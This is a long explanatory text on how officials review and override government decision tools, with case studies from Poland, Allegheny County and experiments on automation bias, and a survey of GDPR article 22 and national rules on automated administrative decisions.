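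The law on building permits is meant to ensure that buildings are safe, and the permit procedure is only a means to that end. A municipality can receive the safety assessment on time, have two officials sign the permit and notify the applicant within the deadline, and the building may still be unsafe because the assessment was poor. Conversely, if nobody uploaded the assessment, the software may record it as not carried out and flag the permit for a safe building.

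Dutch banks and other businesses must report unusual transactions, and an official decree lists indicators for identifying them. Each business has to translate the indicators into its own data and procedures. When companies broke this duty, Hulstijn's impression is that mistakes in the translation mattered more than mistakes in carrying out the duty. A check against the translated rules cannot find a mistake in the translation.

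Hulstijn proposes instead that an organisation should continuously be able to show that every case meets the encoded requirements, that documents support this, and that the requirements match the legislation. When a law, a case or a document changes, the organisation would test the affected cases again. This covers more than the order of steps, but Hulstijn presents it as a vision yet to be built, and a person would still have to judge whether the requirements match the legislation. Until it is built, a municipality depends on its lawyer's random sample of cases, which the lawyer has to check against the law itself, not the model.

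### Correcting the rules from justified overrides

Overrides that reviewers accept as justified can show where a rule needs to change. Van Binsbergen and colleagues mention research that uses the violations a system detects as input for revising its norms. In a benefits office, people should decide on any revision, because the same pattern of overrides can have different causes.

Suppose reviewers have accepted forty overrides for care costs in a year. If the collection officer's published policy already deducts care costs and the model doesn't, the encoding is wrong and a developer should correct it. If the policy ignores care costs, the collection officer has to decide whether to change it and, if so, publish the change. A developer who adds the deduction to the model before then would be changing policy without authority.

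Once the policy has changed, the new condition is short:

```
Open Var care-costs Identified by Int

  Conditioned by mandate(caseworker)
    , income - care-costs <= income-limit || hardship-found(applicant)
```

For the applicant with the ill partner, the program now compares 1,600 − 140 = 1,460 with 1,574 and shows the approval letter as allowed. The caseworker no longer has to justify an override, and the reviewer has one fewer flag. But because `care-costs` is an open fact, the program needs the figure for every applicant, including the great majority who have no care costs. The authority has to weigh an extra question on thousands of forms against forty overrides a year.

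A cluster of overrides may point to a wrong rule, but it may also come from a mistaken instruction circulating in one team or from sympathy with one group of applicants. A reviewer from the same team may share the mistake, so somebody outside the team should read a sample of the motivations before anyone changes the rule. A rule without any overrides may also be wrong, since caseworkers may be following it without thinking.

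It also helps to check which caseworkers override. If three of the office's twenty caseworkers account for all forty overrides, the other seventeen have probably refused applicants with the same costs. The data may not identify those applicants, because the form had no question about care costs. The authority would have to write to the people it refused for being slightly over the limit and ask about their costs. Most of them will have missed the six-week deadline for an objection, and they can't know that a different caseworker would have granted the remission.

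## How often officials overrule a system, and how well

In the hypothetical benefits office, seventeen of the twenty caseworkers never overrode the income limit. They may have agreed with it, or been too busy or too cautious to go against it. Override counts can't distinguish between these explanations, and most research comparing officials' decisions with an independent answer concerns tools that predict how people will behave.

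### Poland's job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres had to sort every unemployed person into one of three "assistance profiles", which determined the training, subsidies and job schemes the person could apply for. A counsellor interviewed the person, software added up points for the answers to 24 questions, and the total set the profile, though the counsellor could change it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that 49.3% of counsellors changed at least one profile, but that they changed only 0.58% of all profiles.

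The two figures are compatible. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, so at that rate a counsellor who profiled each of them once would have changed one or two profiles. An agency that reported only that half its staff had used the override would mislead readers about how closely they checked the tool.

Counsellors had several reasons not to change a profile. They had to type a justification for each change, and a green notice reminded them that the system recorded every change. The ministry could check these changes later. The average interview took 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and most took no more than four in 2015. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, staff mostly lacked the time to consider the result, but they also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change.

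Counsellors almost never overruled the tool. That would be harmless if the tool was nearly always right, but nobody measured how often it was right. In the government's evaluation, 44% of job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed.

The 0.58% also leaves out changes that counsellors made before the software computed anything. They asked open questions and matched the replies to a fixed list that the unemployed person could not see. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for homeless people whom employers rejected for having no address. Some counsellors made sure that homeless people were placed in the third profile, whatever their score. As in Colorado, the log recorded these as normal cases even though an official had steered the outcome.

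The Polish case is relevant to rule-based tools because the software did not learn from data. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, by the same two researchers, analyses the scoring table, which the ministry kept secret until a campaign group, the Panoptykon Foundation, won access to it in court. Each answer carried between 0 and 8 points. More than 22 points put a person in the second profile, and more than 59 in the third. Being a woman added one point. Civil servants had written most of the questionnaire, and a statistician revised it slightly. About a third of the unemployed were put in the third profile. Job centres offered them almost nothing, but they kept free health insurance without having to look for work.

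The points did not come from a statute, so a counsellor who doubted a profile had no article of law to check it against. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the tool used, and the government abolished the system the following year. In a 2025 case study of the algorithm, Mazur found discrepancies with the law that went far beyond adapting legal text for a computer and amounted to political decisions.

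*How Context Matters*, a 2025 mixed-methods study of the same tool, argues that earlier research put too much weight on the mental limitations of individual officials. It identifies policy, organisational, professional and technological influences on how frontline staff oversee a system. On that view, training on automation bias would have done little for a counsellor with four minutes per interview.

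### Allegheny County's faulty scores

Researchers can rarely test whether officials notice a wrong output in real cases, because it would be unethical to deliberately give child protection workers false scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined what workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did when a software fault accidentally gave them wrong scores.

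Staff on the county's child welfare hotline decide whether a report of neglect or abuse needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a predictive model, trained on past reports, that showed a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home was 18 or more, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in". A worker could still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approved.

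For some time, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so some of the scores shown on screen were miscalculated. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions in 27,575 records from January 2015 to December 2017.

The workers responded to the tool but did not always follow it. Of the cases that fell in the mandatory range after recalculation, they investigated 58% before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards, while the overall share of cases investigated stayed at about 45%. They investigated only 66% of the cases labelled mandatory on the screen, overriding about a third of these labels even though each override needed a supervisor. Where the label appeared only because of the fault, they investigated 57% and overrode 43%.

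Workers also caught scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. The visits that followed supported their choices. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low and for 15% of the other families investigated in that range.

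The workers formed their view from the caller's account and the county's own records, which the software fault had not affected. They probably did not detect the fault itself. The study also defines a wrong score as one that differs from what the model should have computed, so a wrong score was not necessarily wrong about the child. Some of the 57% may have deserved an investigation for reasons the model did not cover.

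After talking to county staff, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested several reasons why the review had worked. Workers could see the underlying records and had time to read them. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so colleagues hired later might not do as well. The tool also gave no explanation of its score. An explanation might have exposed the zeros, but it might also have persuaded workers that they no longer needed to look at the records. The study cannot separate the effects of these factors because the county changed none of them during the period.

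### Overrides that add errors

Officials can also use their discretion badly. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, summarises several studies of US judges who receive a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. In Green's summary, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release people, which raised detention rates, and often treated Black defendants more severely than white defendants with the same score. In Kentucky, according to a study cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, part of the racial gap arose because judges in whiter counties followed the tool more often. In Allegheny County, by contrast, introducing the tool slightly narrowed the gap between the rates at which workers investigated reports about Black and white children.

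De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite research on Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that people had miscalculated. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and discount those that were mistakenly severe. Allowing overrides can therefore correct mistakes in one direction but not the other.

Whether review reduces errors depends on how accurate the tool is. Let *e* be the share of the tool's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that officials correct, and *m* the share of right outputs that they wrongly override. Review lowers the total number of errors only if *ec* > (1 − *e*)*m*.

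Suppose a tool gives 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong. Officials correct 30 of the wrong outputs but wrongly change 38 (4%) of the 950 correct ones. The total rises from 50 errors to 58, although officials caught most of the tool's mistakes. If 200 outputs had been wrong, the same officials would have corrected 120 and wrongly changed 32, leaving 112 errors. So equally careful staff can add errors when a tool is accurate and remove many when it is not. This calculation counts all errors equally, but an agency may reasonably accept a few extra wrong approvals to avoid one wrong refusal.

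Officials can show bias when they agree with a system as well as when they overrule it. Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or an existing belief. Survey experiments in the Netherlands tested this with predictions about teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants showed no general automation bias, but they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference. The pattern did not reappear when the researchers repeated the design with civil servants soon after the childcare benefits affair, which may have made them more alert to discrimination.

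### Green's review of 41 policies

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green then compared the documents with research on how people work with algorithms.

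People often cannot do what human oversight policies expect of them. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by adding an official who approves everything. Officials with real discretion misjudge when to use it. Police in London, for example, believed the matches of a live facial recognition system three times as often as the matches were correct. Stricter policies require officials to understand the algorithm and weigh all the evidence, but Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even wrong ones. Automation bias also persisted after training and explicit instructions to check.

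The other conclusion is that oversight policies can excuse a flawed tool. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, when they sentence people. The court doubted the score's accuracy and fairness but relied on judges' discretion to deal with these problems. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the score is useful only if it may change sentences, in which case its quality matters.

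Senior officials and vendors can also shift blame to the staff who use a system. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a facial recognition match, the police chief and the technology companies blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would require agencies to justify in writing why a tool is suitable, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it. Green argues that agencies should improve or stop using a tool that officials often need to override.

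Green's evidence is broad, but it comes mostly from prediction, where nobody knows the right answer at the time. Green mentions the Allegheny study as an exception and does not claim that review can never work. One promising method Green lists is asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. Some agencies already require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override, but Green says researchers still need to test this measure.

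Defenders of individual review mostly specify the conditions it needs. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that technical faults are always a risk, so designers should strengthen officials' ability to spot them. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025), in *Humans in the loop*, ask what options reviewers have, what data they see, whether they have enough time and who is accountable for the result. The Polish counsellors lacked time, while the Allegheny workers had time and data. The legal article *Better together* uses a wider notion of fairness that includes accountability and empathy. An applicant may want an official to listen and to answer for the decision, even if the error rate stays the same.

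Green's advice to repair the tool also has a limit in administrative law. A municipality can add a rule for care costs once they come up often, but it cannot write rules for every special circumstance that article 4:84 requires it to consider. Following the advice literally would mean giving up a tool that works for thousands of ordinary applicants because a few need an exception. Green's demand for evidence before use is easier to accept, and an agency can combine it with review of individual cases.

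### The European Commission's experiment

In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct a discriminatory tool (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each of 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany chose twelve times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. Participants earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

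Of the participants, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI and 477 from a "generic" one. The generic AI considered gender and nationality, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat, while the fair AI considered neither. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not help. Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women, while those with the generic AI disadvantaged women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

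Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, and because they did not, they earned no more on average than the people without AI. These professionals still passed on the tool's discrimination, even though they went against it in nearly half of their choices. An agency could therefore be wrong to take frequent overrides as proof of effective oversight.

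In Gaudeul and colleagues' study, participants' stated preferences influenced their choices to the same degree with either AI or with no AI, so the fair AI neither encouraged people to follow their prejudices nor stopped them. The study's analysis supports this claim, which is narrower than its conclusion that participants overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences.

Thirteen participants took part in interviews and workshops afterwards. They put their company's interests above their own idea of fairness, and said they needed guidance on when to override and lacked feedback on whether earlier decisions had turned out well. The Commission presented the study in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) and recommended clear rules for overriding, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance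 and possible biases.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments also found that biased recommendations influence people, but their results vary more on how readily people follow wrong advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen job applicants' résumés with the help of biased AI recommendations. People's decisions mirrored the AI's bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The bias was 13% lower among participants who first took an implicit association test, which is designed to reveal unconscious bias, though this is a modest gain in a single laboratory task.

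*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the US public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice, which looks like a reason not to worry about automation bias.

The comparison is limited because the 9% is a share of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. It does not show how often people followed a wrong suggestion when they received one. Participants can also reject correct advice more often because they receive more of it. The difference between the groups suggests that background or training matters, but experts can still be misled. In a 2023 study described by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when a suggestion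 was wrong, whatever their level of experience.

### What carries over to a legal status

De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnostic tasks from predictive ones. Automation bias appears mainly in diagnostic tasks, where a right answer exists and a person could in principle find it, such as reading an instrument in a cockpit. People tend to ignore algorithms when the task is to predict the future, such as sales or reoffending. Whether an applicant with an income of 1,600 is within a limit of 1,574 is a diagnostic question, so the findings on judges and bankers apply less well to casework. Caseworkers are more likely to follow a wrong status, as the officials in Colorado did, than to reject a right one.

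Some of Green's pessimism should apply less to rule-based systems. Green argues that checking a prediction is harder than making one, because the algorithm predicts better than the person and often in ways the person can't understand. But a caseworker can check a "not allowed" against an article of law. An override also needs a legal ground that a colleague can check, whereas a judge may detain someone on a general impression of danger.

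Errors in a rule-based tool also cluster in the cases that one faulty rule affects. Officials who know about that rule can consistently overrule it and accept the results of the other rules, so they correct many errors and rarely overturn correct results. With a predictive model, mistakes may be scattered across cases that look alike.

These advantages depend on a caseworker seeing and reading the source, which the Amsterdam tool does not show. The experiments on explanations suggest that showing it could also carry a risk, because a reference to an article could make a wrong status look more authoritative. A caseworker who trusts the citation may check less than one who sees only a red button.

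The effects of workload and habit should apply fully to rule-based tools, because neither depends on how the software reaches its answer. Counsellors overruled the Polish tool, which used fixed rules, far less often than the Allegheny workers overruled a model trained on data. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automation in welfare, reports that caseworkers regularly have to adjust their work to new systems, including rule-based ones, while their organisations' demands keep changing. Officials who learn the job from a tool may also never gain the experience that helped the Allegheny workers disagree with their model.

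Fear of blame may be stronger when a system gives a legal status instead of a risk score. The EDPS notes that people hesitate to override a system because its recommendation might later prove correct. Departing from a risk score looks like a difference of judgment, but going ahead after "not allowed" looks like breaking the law, even where a hardship clause permits it. Selective adherence could also persist. A caseworker can ask one applicant three questions about special circumstances and another none, and the log will record a lawful override for the first and an ordinary refusal for the second.

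Neither Dutch prototype has handled real cases, so nobody knows how often caseworkers would overrule either one. An authority could test this on closed files without risk to applicants. Lawyers would first settle the right outcome of a few hundred old cases, and a developer would give some of them a wrong status, including some marked "allowed". Caseworkers would then decide the cases at their normal speed, some with the article of law on the screen and some without. The authority could count the wrong statuses they corrected and the right ones they overruled. It would still have to monitor real use, because caseworkers don't have to worry about a supervisor's reaction to a practice file.

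## When the law treats a decision as made by a machine

Polish counsellors left more than 99% of profiles as the software had set them. A counsellor was formally responsible for each profile, but a court could still find that the software had made the decision. Such a finding would change the person's rights, because EU data protection law has special rules for decisions made without real human involvement, whether the software follows written rules or learns from data.

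### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since May 2018. Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing ..." if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right applies only if all of these conditions are met.

The article applies only to decisions about human beings, so it protects a resident who asks for remission of a local tax but not a company that applies for a building permit.

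The law treats a decision as made by a machine only if it rests *solely* on automated processing. Most arguments about advisory tools are about the word "solely", because an authority can always point to the official whose name is in the file.

Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or economic situation. Because the law covers automated processing "including" profiling, a rule-based tool can be covered without profiling anyone. A program that compares an income of 1,600 with a limit of 1,574 may not be profiling, but it does process personal data automatically.

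Finally, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. A refusal of remission has a legal effect because the resident still owes the tax. A grant has one too, although the resident is unlikely to complain about it.

Article 22(2) allows solely automated decisions if a contract makes them necessary, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises them and lays down suitable safeguards. Public authorities mostly rely on authorisation by law. Article 22(3) requires an organisation that relies on a contract or consent to at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

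Article 22(4) is stricter about sensitive data, such as health data. A solely automated decision may use such data only with suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a basis in a law that serves a substantial public interest. This could affect a municipality that adds care costs to its rule model. Spending on night care reveals that somebody in the household is ill, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which reveal sensitive information indirectly also count as sensitive. If the software decided alone, deducting these costs could require a stronger legal basis than the rest of the calculation.

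People also have a right to information about automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied to their data, and that handing over a formula is not enough. Explaining a decision should be easier for an authority with a rule-based system than with a learning model, but only if the system can trace how it reached a result. eFLINT's interpreters cannot yet do this.

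### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused an applicant a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency about its data and the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the decisions.

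The Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

The Court's reasoning was partly practical. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could treat its score as mere preparation and would not have to explain it. The lender would have to answer for the refusal without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so neither would explain the score to the applicant.

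The Court also settled that article 22(1) is a prohibition, although its wording describes a right. An organisation can break it even if the person never objects. That matters in benefits offices, where many applicants do not know that software was involved.

The ruling leaves open how strongly somebody must rely on an output, since the Court set no percentage. The case concerned a probability that a separate company calculated for use in private contracts, so lawyers can dispute how far the ruling extends to a legal status that an authority computes for its own staff.

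### A label that caseworkers almost never overrule

The case for treating a "not allowed" label as a decision is strong where a refusal follows almost automatically. If a municipality refuses 10,000 applications with that label in a year and grants 20, the label is about as decisive for applicants as the SCHUFA score was for borrowers.

Article 22 can apply even if the label itself is not a decision. If caseworkers approve whatever the screen shows, the municipality's refusal rests solely on automated processing. The SCHUFA judgment adds most when one organisation computes the label and another acts on it. If a national agency marked people as "not entitled" and municipalities followed the mark, the agency could be responsible for an automated decision even though it never sent anyone a refusal.

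A low override rate does not prove that the machine made the decisions. If a statute sets the limit without exceptions and the income figures are right, a careful official would agree with the label nearly every time. Lenders, by contrast, were free to lend despite a poor score, so the score clearly influenced them if they hardly ever did. If the limit is only a policy rule, it is more suspicious when officials never depart from it, because Dutch authorities have to consider special circumstances.

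Override counts also leave out some of the human work. A caseworker who notices that the income of 1,600 includes a one-off back payment, and corrects the figure before the tool computes a status, has changed the outcome without overriding anything. But if the caseworker only types in the applicant's figures and the software then produces and sends the letter, nobody has considered the result.

An authority that wants to show that its caseworkers make the decisions needs records of how long they spend on a file, how often they correct facts, and what they conclude when they assess a sample of cases before seeing the system's status. A test on closed files with deliberately wrong statuses would also be better evidence than a statement in the privacy notice that an official takes every decision.

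### Meaningful human involvement

EU data protection regulators set out the basic test in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Human oversight must be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. An organisation cannot escape article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", for example by having an employee routinely apply automatic results without any real influence on them.

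In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), opened a consultation on more detailed guidance. It grouped the practical questions under people, technology and design, process, and governance. Applied to a remission tool, they might become:

- Does the caseworker have a mandate to depart from the label, and enough legal knowledge to see when it is wrong?
- Does the screen show the payslips and the source of the rule, or only a red button?
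- Does the caseworker look at the file before the letter goes out, with enough time to read it?
- Who checks whether the review works, and who can change the arrangements if it doesn't?

A tool with a good override button can fail such a test if the office has too few staff. The Amsterdam prototype would have difficulty with the question about the screen because it does not link its labels to articles of law.

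In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated on suspicion of fraud. Uber argued that a specialist team had investigated the drivers and that two employees had to agree before a deactivation. The lower court had accepted this as human involvement, but the appeal court did not, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the employees had and nobody had spoken to the drivers. It concluded that the human involvement had been little more than symbolic.

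The ruling is a warning to offices that rely on the four-eyes principle, because two signatures do not prove that either person thought about the case. A short statement of reasons that mentions the applicant's circumstances would be better evidence of that than a second name in the log.

### The Uber fine of 2026

In August 2026 the AP fined Uber €824,990,000 over other deactivations. The European Data Protection Board, in which Europe's data protection authorities cooperate, summarised the case in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation could become permanent. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that there was no human review.

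The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The French regulator passed the case to the AP because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The AP found that Uber had broken the prohibition in article 22 and told drivers too little about the automated decisions. Uber has ended the violations but appealed, and no court has given a final judgment.

The AP applied article 22 to Uber's temporary deactivations too, because drivers lost their income from Uber while they lasted. A benefits office whose software suspends a payment until an official has looked into a suspicion should expect the same objection. Even if the official's review is thorough, the family goes without the money until it is finished. The case does not help an authority judge how much review is enough, because Uber's software acted without any.

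### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. One proposal would reword article 22 as a list of situations where solely automated decisions are permitted, instead of a right with exceptions. It would also make clear that an organisation can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have taken the decision.

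The package consists of separate proposals. The changes to the EU's AI Act have gone ahead and postpone its duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen*. The GDPR proposal had not changed article 22 by June 2026, when the Austrian government sent its parliament a bill that relied on the article's original wording.

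The rewording would matter more to banks and online shops than to a municipality. A public authority would still need a law that authorises its automated decisions. The word "solely" would also remain, so a caseworker's involvement would have to be as real as it is now.

### The Netherlands, Germany, Finland and Sweden

Since article 22 lets national law authorise automated decisions, the rules differ between countries. The 2018 Dutch act implementing the GDPR allows them where they are necessary to meet a legal obligation or carry out a task in the public interest, as long as they are not based on profiling. The authority must take suitable protective measures. Speeding fines fit these conditions well.

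A Dutch municipality using the remission tool therefore does not automatically break the law if a court finds that its caseworkers only press a button. It would have to argue that automation was necessary and that comparing income with the limit was not profiling, and it would need to have informed applicants properly. An authority that believed a human was deciding is unlikely to have prepared any of this.

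German law, as written, is stricter. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, software may issue a decision by itself only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment (room to judge how a vague term applies). The section does not cover a tool that advises an official, because the decision is not fully automatic. A German authority could therefore use a rule model to prepare a discretionary decision, but an official would have to exercise the discretion.

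The section does not cover German social benefits law, which has its own provision allowing full automation as long as nothing about the case calls for an official to handle it. Authorities must also consider relevant facts that a person reports and the automatic procedure would miss. An applicant who writes about a partner's illness in a free-text box should therefore not receive a standard automated refusal.

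The *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026), published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, amended the federal Administrative Procedure Act in July 2026 but left section 35a unchanged. The states have their own procedure acts, and Bavaria may go further. The state government's *Fünftes Modernisierungsgesetz Bayern* (2026), a bill of 15 July, would add a sentence that lets software issue decisions entirely by itself and contains no condition about discretion. Another sentence would allow fully automatic procedures and the use of AI unless other rules provide otherwise.

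Finland added a chapter on automated decisions to its Administrative Procedure Act in May 2023. An authority may automate a matter if nothing in it needs case-by-case judgment, and the decision must follow processing rules that people have written in advance based on the law. The chapter is therefore intended for encoded rule models and excludes models that derive their own rules from data.

The Finnish Act also allows an official to judge the part of a case that needs individual assessment and the software to then complete the decision. For example, a caseworker might decide whether night care is a special circumstance and leave the calculation and letter to the system. The result is still an automated decision under Finnish law, so the authority must first adopt and publish a formal decision to use the system. The applicant must be able to request a free review by a person, unless the authority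 granted what they asked for.

Sweden has the shortest rule. Its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, allows one official, several officials together or an automated process to make a decision. It does not exclude discretionary decisions from automation. Municipalities had less freedom at first because the act governing them allowed committees to delegate decisions only to people, but parliament changed that in 2022.

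Swedish administrative law permits all these arrangements, so whether a caseworker really checks the label matters less there. The GDPR still applies, however, and the Swedish Act contains no special right to a decision by a person, so people have to rely on general rights, such as the right to reasons and to appeal. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice listed human intervention among the safeguards that a national law must provide, so it is doubtful whether the general Swedish permission is enough by itself.

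### Austria's section 18a

Austrian law has so far required an official to approve every written decision, even when a computer prints thousands of them. The new section 18a of the General Administrative Procedure Act makes an exception. The lower house passed it on 23 September 2026 with the votes of the governing parties, as Cornelißen reports, and the Freedom Party and the Greens voted against it. The upper house approved it on 8 October, according to APA-OTS's parliamentary press release *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026).

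Under its final provisions, the Austrian government's bill *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz 1991 und das Verwaltungsstrafgesetz 1991 geändert* takes effect at the end of the day on which the government publishes it in the official gazette. Before an authority can automate any procedures, a ministry or other highest authority, or failing that the authority itself, must name the types of case in a regulation. The authority must then announce them on its website, and it may automate only procedures that begin after the announcement.

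Under the Austrian government's notes to the bill (*Erläuterungen*), a decision is fully automated if software generates its content and no official checks and confirms it before it goes out. It is still fully automated if officials carry out random checks or if an official starts the process by entering data. If software produces a draft and an official comprehensively examines its content and then confirms it, the ordinary rule on human approval applies.

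A tool whose output a caseworker can override therefore falls outside section 18a only if the caseworker does the examination that the notes describe. The notes do not cover an official who clicks "approve" on fifty drafts in an hour. Such approvals formally satisfy the old rule but hardly serve its purpose. Whether a decision counts as automated could have serious consequences, because an automated decision in a type of case that no regulation covers has no legal effect. If the authority breaks one of the other conditions, such as the duty to test the system, the decision is unlawful but stands until someone challenges it.

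Section 18a does not exclude discretionary decisions. According to the notes, it best suits mass procedures that the law largely determines, but an authority may also automate simple discretionary decisions if it can settle in advance how it will use its discretion. This resembles a policy rule, except that no official can depart from it. For example, an ill partner's care costs would count only if the rules already provided for them.

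The recipient of a fully automated decision can object within two weeks without giving a reason. The objection cancels the decision, and an official must make the new one. This safeguard works only for people who realise that an official might decide differently, so the decision must state that it was fully automated. Recipients of automated penalty notices cannot use the two-week objection but keep their existing remedies.

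The government considered a weaker remedy, an ordinary appeal in which the authority may reconsider its decision. Some Austrian lawyers argue that this satisfies the GDPR. The government also doubted whether the list of safeguards in article 22(3) binds national legislators, because that paragraph mentions only contracts and consent. It still chose the direct right to a human decision, which is safer after SCHUFA.

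Under section 18a, an authority must also keep a "determining influence" over the process. This requires a sufficiently traceable system, a documented test before use, the ability to intervene, and continuing checks. The notes treat rule-based systems more favourably than learning ones. Where transparent rules fix the result in advance, the head of the authority can approve the system, and each decision then derives from the authority's will. With a learning system, the authority must also be able to trace the training data. The notes generally rule out systems that keep changing how they reach results.

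*No Human Required*, by the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works, calls the power to issue fully automated decisions in the earlier ministerial draft contentious and notes that the draft left the types of eligible procedure largely to secondary legislation. In the upper house, the Green member Elisabeth Kittl warned of legal uncertainty because an authority can cancel or change an automated decision on its own initiative within two months. The authority needs a way to correct a faulty rule that has affected thousands of people, but it must spare acquired rights as far as possible. It can make corrections in a person's favour at any time, so the two-month limit mainly protects people from losing what they have received.

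### The United Kingdom since February 2026

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced article 22 of the UK GDPR, which the UK had inherited from the EU, with articles 22A to 22D. These have been in force since 5 February 2026. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing whether there was such involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling.

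The new regime generally permits solely automated decisions with significant effects. The organisation must inform the person, let them make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions based wholly or partly on sensitive data, which need explicit consent, or a contract or law that meets further conditions, including a substantial public interest. Under article 22D, ministers can make regulations about which cases do or do not involve meaningful human involvement, without a new Act.

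These articles don't apply to a remission tool if caseworkers examine each file. If caseworkers only approve the tool's labels, the council may still use it but must give applicants the safeguards. The question matters more for IPIC, the Home Office tool that recommends immigration enforcement steps, because its screens show information about vulnerability, which may include health. If a court found that officials accept recommendations without meaningful review, decisions based on such information would have to meet the conditions for sensitive data. The UK regulator's 2024 finding that IPIC was not an automated decision-making tool predates these articles.

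### The same tool in six countries

In all six countries, a rule-based tool falls outside the rules on automated decisions if a caseworker examines the case and can really depart from the label. The countries differ in what happens when the caseworker's role is only a formality.

| Country | When software may decide alone | If caseworkers approve labels without checking |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Where necessary for a legal or public task, without profiling | Lawful only if the authority meets those conditions and has safeguards |
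| Germany | Where a legal provision permits it and there is no discretion; benefits law has its own test | Unlawful without such a basis |
| Finland | Where people wrote the rules and no case-by-case judgment remains | Lawful only if the authority formally adopted the system and offers human review |
| Sweden | Generally | Allowed by administrative law, but doubtful under the GDPR |
| Austria | In types of case named in a regulation, after testing | Possibly without legal effect if no regulation covers the case |
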